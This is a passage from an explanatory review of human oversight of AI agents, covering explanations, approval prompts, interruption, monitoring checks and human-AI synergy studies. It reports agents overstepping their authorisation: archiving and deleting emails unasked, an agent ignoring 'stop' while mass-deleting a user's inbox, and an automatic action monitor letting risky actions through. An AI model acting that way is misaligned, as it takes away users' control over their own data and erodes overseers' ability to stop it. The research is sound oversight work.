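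These ratings are opinions about short written scenarios, and 45% of the participants were software engineers. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than did people who hadn't experienced it but thought it plausible. This may partly be a selection effect, because people who didn't notice a failure wouldn't know they had experienced it.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people catch hidden errors in an agent's work. Thirty-six people did programming tasks with an agent that returned correct code, code that visibly failed, or faulty code that passed the automatic checks. They readily caught the visible failures but often missed the hidden faults, while feeling highly confident. Many checked the code, but their checks were too general to expose the fault, or they misread the evidence they found.

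### When a check is worth the trouble

Skipping a check can be sensible. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent has made a serious mistake, $d$ the chance that a check catches it, $L$ the loss from a mistake nobody catches, and $c$ the cost of checking. If a mistake costs nothing to put right once someone finds it, checking is worthwhile when

$$c < p\,d\,L.$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has put a client's message among those it will permanently delete tonight. The translator can read the whole action log, or a short list of affected messages from people she has written to before. The invented figures below are in minutes:

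| Check | Time it takes | Chance of catching the mistake | Average saving if the mistake costs 3 hours | Average saving if it costs 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 30 | 90% | 16 | 216 |
| Short list | 3 | 70% | 13 | 168 |

With three hours at stake, reading the full log takes 30 minutes and saves an average of 16, so she should skip it. The short list is worth reading even though it catches fewer mistakes. With 40 hours at stake, both checks save more time than they take, and the full log saves about 21 minutes more than the short list, net of the time spent on each.

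Now suppose the agent adds a reassuring explanation, and she comes to believe the chance of a mistake is only 1%. With three hours at stake, reading the short list now seems to save just over a minute but takes three, so she doesn't read it. If the real chance is still 10%, the explanation has made her worse off.

### Why explanations can increase overreliance

Researchers encountered this problem before language models were widely used. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether or not it was right, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recount in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

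Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, replied that earlier studies had covered only a narrow range of cases. They argued that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit. An explanation should therefore reduce how often people accept wrong answers if it makes checking easier, but not if checking it takes as much effort as doing the task. A paragraph on why a message looks like an advertisement gives the translator more to read, while a link to the sentence that the agent misread lets her see the mistake at once.

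Another approach, called "cognitive forcing", makes people think whether they want to or not, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the system's. According to *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such designs reduced overreliance, but that people preferred less demanding versions, with which they did worse.

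Much of this earlier work used systems that explained their outputs by, for instance, highlighting parts of an image. Language models write fluent arguments, which may be more persuasive. In a 2025 study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, a language model's explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model showed sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Sources let readers check an answer against something other than the model's own argument.

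### Does displayed reasoning help?

Palod and colleagues tested the reasoning that models write out before answering. They gave 125 people mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

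| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Full written reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full written reasoning accepted more right answers and the same share of wrong ones, so they judged slightly better overall. Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning persuades people without informing them, which is somewhat more negative than these results support. But the reasoning didn't help people catch errors, which is what an overseer most needs to do.

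Showing arguments on both sides gave the best result on wrong answers, but it beat showing nothing by about seven judgements in a hundred, which could easily be chance. The large AI companies tend to show users something closer to the summary than to the full reasoning.

The form of the reasoning may also matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted single errors in reasoning written by GPT-5 and showed it to 50 people in six formats. The most popular format gave a plan and then carried it out. With it, people identified the faulty step 57% of the time, compared with 95% for plain step-by-step reasoning. They also mistakenly saw errors in 19% of the error-free versions, compared with 8% for the plain format.

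Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the gap in false alarms is only about three people. The gap in finding errors is harder to dismiss. Still, everyone saw the same problem six times, sometimes with an error and sometimes without, so they could compare versions, which ordinary users can't do.

Missing steps are especially hard to notice in any display of reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), omissions were the hardest errors for people to detect, and people tended to trust flawed reasoning if they agreed with its answer.

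### Making an agent's work quicker to check

If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, a display that makes checking easier should help people catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a display for Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

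The first study used the existing display, which showed a text log and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

The second study compared three new summaries of finished jobs. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People used each summary on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little else. The checklist at least showed them the requirements the answer had to meet.

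In the final study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log and compared this display with the ordinary one. People took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the old. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The detailed results imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from no longer rejecting right answers. When people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old.

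Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and many participants redid the task in the browser, which may have evened out the results. The checklist was quicker to read, but its ticks were only as reliable as the agent's own account, which the researchers used to prepare it by hand. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick.

### Pista: inspecting a spreadsheet step by step

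The displays in that experiment described finished jobs. Pista, a spreadsheet agent from Sabouri and colleagues, lets people inspect work in progress. It begins with an editable list of assumptions, such as how to treat missing values. It then pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause it explains the step and shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user only has to check that formula. Users can also ask a question, change the step, or start a new branch and keep the old version for comparison.

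Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, each did two five-part financial tasks, one with Pista and one with a version of the same agent that lacked these features. That version changed the spreadsheet directly and wrote a summary.

| Average per person | Ordinary agent | Pista |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed correctly | 50% | 53% |
| Issues found | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Relevant points when explaining the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |
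| Words per prompt | 27.6 | 12.9 |

One participant said the walkthrough had pointed them to a rule for colouring cells that they wouldn't have thought to check. Five said the list of assumptions had flagged discrepancies they would have missed. Participants also felt more in control with Pista and found it easier to see what the agent had changed.

The evidence that users caught more errors is weak. The difference in issues found is about six across all 16 people, and the count includes problems that the software flagged. A higher count could also mean there were more errors to find.

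A study of this size can detect large differences in how people experience two systems, but it provides very little evidence about the quality of the finished spreadsheets. If each person's two scores were unrelated, Pista's true effect on task success could plausibly range from 24 percentage points worse to 30 points better. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the displays from the effects of the pauses, editing and branches, because Pista had all of them and the ordinary agent had none. Outside a one-hour session, people might start clicking through the pauses without reading.

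Many participants trusted Pista more because they could inspect each step. One said that this trust meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Checking less would make sense if Pista made fewer mistakes, but the finished work was about as accurate with either agent.

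## Approving, interrupting and correcting

Pista's users could correct a step because the software stopped and waited for them. Most agents offer less control. They ask the user before some actions, provide a stop button, and leave the user to repair what they can afterwards. How much these controls protect people depends on whether people use them at the right moment and whether the agent obeys.

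### Four ways to step in

A user can intervene at four points in a job:

- Approving a plan: the user reads what the agent intends to do and accepts, changes or rejects it before work starts.
- Approving an action: the agent stops before a particular action, such as deleting a message, and asks for permission. This question is an approval prompt.
- Interrupting: the user stops the agent while it works, then gives it new instructions or takes over.
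- Undoing: the user reverses something the agent has done.

People also set limits beforehand, such as which folders an agent may access. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that much of their oversight was meant to prevent mistakes, not just catch them afterwards.

The translator can't tell from a plan to "archive old newsletters" that the agent will also follow the unsubscribe links. If she had to approve every action, she would see the first of those links before the agent followed it, but with 4,000 messages she might face hundreds of questions. Interrupting helps only if she is watching, and undoing helps only if she finds the mistake while she can still reverse it.

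When a user stops an agent, its designers must also have decided what happens to an action already in progress, as *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out after examining 22 agent systems. Suppose the translator presses stop while the agent is moving 300 messages to a new folder. If it halts at once, her messages may be split between two folders, but if it finishes the step first, it moves messages she was trying to keep in place.

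### How often to check a long job

Many agents show their work for approval only at the end. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise such agents. When a result was wrong, people usually read through the steps from the beginning until they found the mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

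A simplified version of the researchers' calculation shows what earlier checks can save. Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and one wrong step spoils all the later ones. If the user checks after $N$ steps, the average number of steps the agent has to redo because of its first error is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{N}(1-p)\,p^{m-1}(N-m+1) = N-\frac{p(1-p^N)}{1-p}.$$

With 20 steps and $p = 0.95$, a single check at the end leads to an average of 7.8 repeated steps. Checking after every five steps reduces this to 2.8 in total, so three extra checks save five steps of rework. If the agent gets 99% of steps right, the same three checks save only 1.4 steps and may not be worth the trouble. (These figures leave out new errors that the agent makes during the rework.)

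The full model also includes the time people spend checking and searching, and it places the check points to minimise the total. Zhou and colleagues tested it with 48 people who supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the model's check points than with one check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the model's check points. The experiment didn't test checking after every step.

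The model assumes that people notice any error in the work they check, and the experiments on displays found that they often don't.

### Why watching is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are badly suited to supervising automated systems. She wrote about industrial plants where an operator monitored a process controlled by a machine. Designers had automated the process because the machine controlled it better than a person could, yet they relied on a person to check that the machine was working properly.

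Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators also can't check a machine's decision in real time if it decides faster than they can or uses more information than they can take in. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. When something goes wrong, they need time to work out what state the process is in before they can act, and they may have lost some of the skill they need.

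Some plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings at regular intervals. Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approval prompts have the same weakness, since users can click them without reading.

### What people do with approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests to take an action but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

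If 97% of the requests are harmless and useful, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people aren't reading. The contrast with plans is more suggestive, but the two decisions differ. People see a plan once, before the work starts, and may reject it because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous. Prompts appear in the middle of other work and often show a technical command. A high rejection rate also doesn't mean that people find the flaws. In the experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, few participants recognised which plans were faulty.

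People do admit to paying less attention over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 107 software practitioners answered questions about permission requests:

- 47.7% said they read the requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skim them.
- 20.6% said they approve by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

One interviewee said that careful checking would defeat the point of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed its permission prompts or told it to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

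*Let the Agent Do It?* therefore recommends that software not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only show that someone is tired of clicking. It also suggests letting people reject either a single action or the whole approach behind it. If the translator refuses to let the agent delete one newsletter, her refusal doesn't show whether she wants to keep that issue or doesn't want the agent to delete anything.

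### One dangerous command among the safe ones

Testing whether people read approval prompts requires showing them a request they should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Approving the command did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

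The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automatic check called auto mode, which blocked 937, or 89.0%. From the figures Anthropic gives, it is possible to work out how far the two overlapped:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
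| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the person and the automatic check to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That catch rate is only 0.6 percentage points higher than the check's alone, and reaching it requires the person to answer every prompt.

This is less than two independent safeguards would provide. If testers had blocked the commands that the check missed at their overall rate, they would have blocked about 16 of those 116, for a combined rate of 90.5%. They blocked only six, probably because the commands that got past the check were also harder for people to recognise.

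Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in the session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This fits what Bainbridge wrote about attention, though fatigue may not explain the whole drop. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later figure may include more of the careless testers.

The automatic check doesn't tire, and it uses different information from the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the check's decision. The experiments on written reasoning found that such explanations can persuade people. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty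 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user about each action.

The 89% figure warrants caution. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to justify making it the default. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the practice environment, and people guarding their own files might read more carefully. But they would have to do more than six times as well to match the check. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether a few people are reliably careful or everyone is occasionally careful.

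A catch rate also means little without the rate of false alarms, because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In earlier tests by Anthropic, its check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Commands that are dangerous in any context, like those in the experiment, are presumably easier to judge than ones that depend on what the user meant. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

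Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

### People who catch more

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants had no software background and supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested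 actions.

Several differences from Anthropic's study could explain the higher rate. The prompts described each action in plain words, there were only 18 in the whole session, and more than a third should have been refused. The harm was also easier for someone without technical knowledge to see. But the measure is less clear-cut. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. The call counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it, though some of the 30 may have thought it a good idea.

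A second group answered prompts only when an automatic review passed an action on to them, and blocked 53.9%. A third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40%, even though thinking about each rule once, calmly, might seem the best way to avoid fatigue.

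The main reason was that people put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When overreaching actions then came up, they approved 67% of them, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Setting rules may have made people feel safer, but Yan didn't test this. The comparison is imperfect because Yan assigned all the later recruits to the rules group. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

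### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Users can skip approval prompts and still keep control of an agent. Anthropic's field study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more, stopping the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work from a user's message until the agent stops. Anthropic suggests that users shift from approving every action, which leaves little reason to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong.

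People interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or a correction in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others had enough help to continue alone (7%) or wanted to do the next step themselves (7%).

The agent also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 11% of stops were to get approval for an action. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Users don't have to notice a problem themselves if the agent raises it, but this doesn't help when the agent is confident and wrong.

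Anthropic reads the figures as evidence of active monitoring, which is plausible but goes further than the data. An interruption means that someone noticed something, but the data can't show how many errors went unnoticed. People who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start, and they may take on harder tasks that need more corrections. The users were also overwhelmingly writing software, which they can test afterwards.

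Interruption becomes less reliable as runs get longer. The typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Bainbridge would expect a person watching a quiet screen for that long to lose concentration.

### Predicting when a user will step in

If people can't watch an agent all the time, software might learn when they would want to step in, and ask for their input at those moments. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected 400 records of people and an agent working together on websites. Twenty people each did ten set tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and ten tasks of their own choice. They could pause the agent, act themselves and hand control back.

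Some interventions corrected errors, and others helped the agent with pages it couldn't operate, such as those with complicated menus. People also stepped in when they realized they had left something out of their request. For example, a person who asks an agent to buy toothpaste may not think about the brand until the agent picks the wrong one.

The researchers sorted the participants into four groups:

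| Style | How often they stepped in | What they did with control |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | Left it with the agent |
| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late | Tended to keep it and finish the task |
| Hands-on | Often | Passed it back and forth |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | Consistently gave it back |

The researchers chose the number of groups beforehand, and with 20 people the average group has only five members, so the styles are best taken as a description of these participants.

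Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the user would intervene. The models received a screenshot, the structure of the page, the history of the task and the action the agent proposed. The researchers report an improvement of 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points in accuracy over the same models before training, which sounds better than it is:

| Prediction method | Steps predicted correctly | F1 score for interventions |
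|---|---|---|
| Always predict an intervention | 14.7% | 0.257 |
| Never predict an intervention | 85.3% | 0 |
| Gemma 27B before training | 23.9% | 0.264 |
| Gemma 27B after training | 85.3% | 0.302 |

People intervened at about one step in seven, so a program that never predicts an intervention is right 85.3% of the time. The best trained model only matched that accuracy. The F1 score is more informative because it combines the share of real interventions that the model predicted with the share of its predicted interventions that were real, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training raised it from 0.264 to 0.302, which is not much above the 0.257 for always predicting an intervention. The trained model timed its predictions better, but most of the gain in accuracy came from learning that people usually don't step in.

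The researchers also built the prediction into a working web agent, which asked for help only when the model predicted an intervention. Sixteen people tried it and rated it on six questions about topics such as control, effort and speed. Their ratings were on average 36.8% higher than earlier ratings of the version without prediction. However, only four of them had used both versions, and the researchers did not assign people to versions at random. The four who returned may have been the ones who liked the first version most, and the new participants may have been more generous raters.

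Even a model that perfectly predicts when users step in may not identify every case where they should. If users overlook a certain kind of error, the records contain no interventions for it, and the model learns not to ask about it. The model could reduce pointless interruptions while leaving users just as exposed to the errors they tend to miss.

### Does the agent stay within its instructions?

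All these controls depend on the agent asking when it should and stopping when told to. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether agents do only what the user has authorised. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. It gives her the list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotions. She loses nothing important, but the agent has made decisions she meant to make herself.

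The researchers started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped and turned them into 286 tasks. Each task has three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and one or more actions that the instruction doesn't authorise. Every task can be completed without the unauthorised actions, but the test environment doesn't block them, so it measures whether the agent holds back by itself. The agent can also question a simulated user, who answers but refuses anything outside the original request.

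Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations.

Overstepping was largely unrelated to competence. Of the runs in which the agent completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorised action, which a user who checks only whether the job is done would miss. More reasoning barely changed the rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures of the job (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions in the material (17.6%). Developers may have trained their models more to resist attacks than to avoid taking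 too much initiative.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, effort and subject area. But they didn't randomly assign which agents consulted the user, so whatever leads an agent to ask might also make it more careful.

Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. They built the tasks from known failures and put pressure on the agent to repeat them, so the rate in everyday work could be much lower. It could also be higher, because the tasks had a five-minute limit and the test counted only the unauthorised actions the researchers had listed in advance. Longer jobs give an agent more opportunities to overstep and more time to lose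 track of what the user said.

### An instruction is not a lock

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages at high speed without asking. She repeatedly told it to stop, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it "like I was defusing a bomb", as she wrote in a post quoted in Ahmed's Fortune article *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026).

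Yue had tested the agent on a small practice inbox, where it followed the instruction to ask first. Her real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long job the software compresses the earlier part of the conversation to make room. Yue's own explanation is that the instruction disappeared in this compression. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but thought she might have missed one. Accounts differ on how many messages she lost.

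Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but she had prepared better than most people do. She knew the subject, tried the agent on something harmless and gave it a clear instruction. She had learned from the small inbox that the agent would ask first, but it stopped asking when the job grew, so more practice on small inboxes would only have made her more confident.

Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced limit. The effect of "Confirm before acting" depends on whether the model still has the text and how it interprets it. An enforced limit uses ordinary software, placed between the agent and the mailbox, to refuse every delete command until the user approves it, even if the agent has lost the instruction. Similarly, typing "stop" gives the model another message to interpret, whereas shutting down the program ends the work regardless of the model's interpretation.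 A user therefore needs to be able to shut the agent down from anywhere, including from a phone.

Enforced limits bring back the problem of too many prompts, unless they cover only the actions that matter most. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when an action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope of the job. In Anthropic's February study, a model judged that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions were irreversible. At that rate, an agent would need confirmation for roughly eight irreversible actions in every 1,000 actions it took.

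Cleaning up an inbox would probably involve more actions that are hard to undo, since it includes deleting messages, unless the agent can only move them to a folder that empties after 30 days. Following an unsubscribe link or emailing a client is harder to undo than moving a message, so the software should still ask the translator first.

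## Whether people and AI do better together

Checking and correcting an agent takes time, and some corrections make the result worse. A person can therefore steer carefully and still do worse than the agent would have alone. Whether researchers count the pair as a success depends largely on what they compare it with.

### Two standards

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish *human augmentation*, where a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, from *human-AI synergy*, where they do better than either alone. Augmentation is the relevant standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If the AI could do the job by itself and only the result matters, involving a person makes sense only if there is synergy.

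Suppose a clerk has to decide whether each of 100 insurance claims is valid. Alone, she gets 70 right, and an AI system gets 85 right. When the system advises and she decides, they get 80 right. This is augmentation, because the advice helped her get ten more right, but not synergy, because she would have got 85 right by accepting all of it.

To see what went wrong, we need to know how their mistakes overlap. In this example:

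| | Clerk right | Clerk wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 60 | 25 |
| System wrong | 10 | 5 |

They agree on 65 claims, so the advice gives her no reason to change her mind about those. They disagree on 35, and the system is right about 25 of them. If she tossed a coin for each disagreement, she would average 77.5 correct decisions overall, so 80 is only slightly better than guessing whom to believe. The pair's score is

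$$85 + \text{system errors she fixes} - \text{correct advice she rejects}.$$

She might reach 80 by fixing five of the AI's errors and rejecting ten of its correct answers. To exceed the AI's 85, she has to fix more errors than she introduces. If she always knew when to trust the AI's answer over her own, the pair would get 95 right.

She therefore has to recognise the ten claims on which she is right and the system is wrong. She disagrees with the system on all 35, so she needs some other clue to identify the ten, such as a document the system never received or experience of which claims it tends to get wrong.

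### Experiments before the current models

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments used different scales, so they converted the results to Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners (g = −0.23). The comparison with the better partner depended on the task and on who was stronger:

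| Experiments | Pair compared with the better partner (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| Person stronger than AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than person | −0.54 |

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text. With only 34 results for creation tasks, the true gain could be zero, but the difference from decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks are easier to share, because a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

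One team of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people working with the AI 69%. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and people working with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. This would explain both results, though the experiments didn't test it directly.

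In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving advice, which is different from delegating a long task to an agent. The synergy standard also puts pairs at a slight disadvantage. If a person and an AI are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in any given experiment, and the pair has to beat that higher score.

### Studies with generative AI

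In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They used language models to search for studies, read them and extract the results. The new analysis covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner working alone (g = −0.35).

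The larger shortfall doesn't show that pairs are getting worse, because the margins of error of the two analyses overlap and the new figure shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual experiments. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, whereas 451 compared pairs with people alone. We therefore can't tell from most experiments on working with generative AI whether the person improved on what the AI would have done.

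Pairs did better on both standards when they divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, although they made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, so these findings are better treated as hypotheses to test. The newer analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so most of the models in it are probably well behind current ones.

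Using language models to do the review could introduce errors too. A model from another company checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

A large experiment shows how hard it is for people and AI together to beat the AI alone when the AI is more accurate than the people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people questions that tested knowledge, reading of long documents and the ability to detect deception. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of up to three people was right 49.9% of the time. For each question, software then chose between the two answers based on how confident the model and the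 people were. The chosen answers were right 69.3% of the time. That is about four more correct answers than the model gave alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even always choosing correctly between their answers would have raised the score to only about 78%. The software had trouble finding those questions because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the deception questions, the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

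Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but only 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, which could be chance. People improved mainly by agreeing with the model when it was right. The participants were laypeople recruited online, and experts might have caught more of the model's errors.

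Other recent results are mixed. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found synergy in a stock management experiment, where people who received a language model's advice scored about 10% higher than the better of the person alone and the model alone. Everyone, including the model, also had recommendations from a conventional planning algorithm, so people who received the model's advice were using two systems.

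*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a forecasting tournament about new ventures. Adding the best human's predictions to those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve accuracy, and combining strong forecasters with weaker ones generally made the predictions worse. The researchers combined the forecasts afterwards, so the people had no chance to discuss them with the models.

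The experiments on steering also had mixed results. Shared control of a robot arm worked better than either partner alone, but human approval added almost nothing to an automatic check.

### When the AI has to steer the person

Sometimes the AI can't do the job alone because the person holds some of the controls. A phone company's support agent can look up an account and switch on roaming, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation by having another language model play the customer, with its own controls for a simulated phone.

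GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the 114 tasks when it had to guide the customer, and o4-mini solved 42%. When the agent had all the controls, including those on the phone, the success rate was 18 percentage points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini. Barres and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of communicating and coordinating with a user. Some of the gap may instead arise because an agent with all the controls also received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as solving it, while an agent guiding the customer had to learn this through conversation.

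The scores are out of date, since both models are from the first half of 2025. The simulated customer was also an imperfect substitute for a real one, making mistakes in eight of the 50 conversations that the researchers reviewed. But the test still separates two abilities that ordinary benchmarks mix up or ignore. An agent may know how to fix a phone and still fail to guide its owner through the steps.

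### Developers with and without AI

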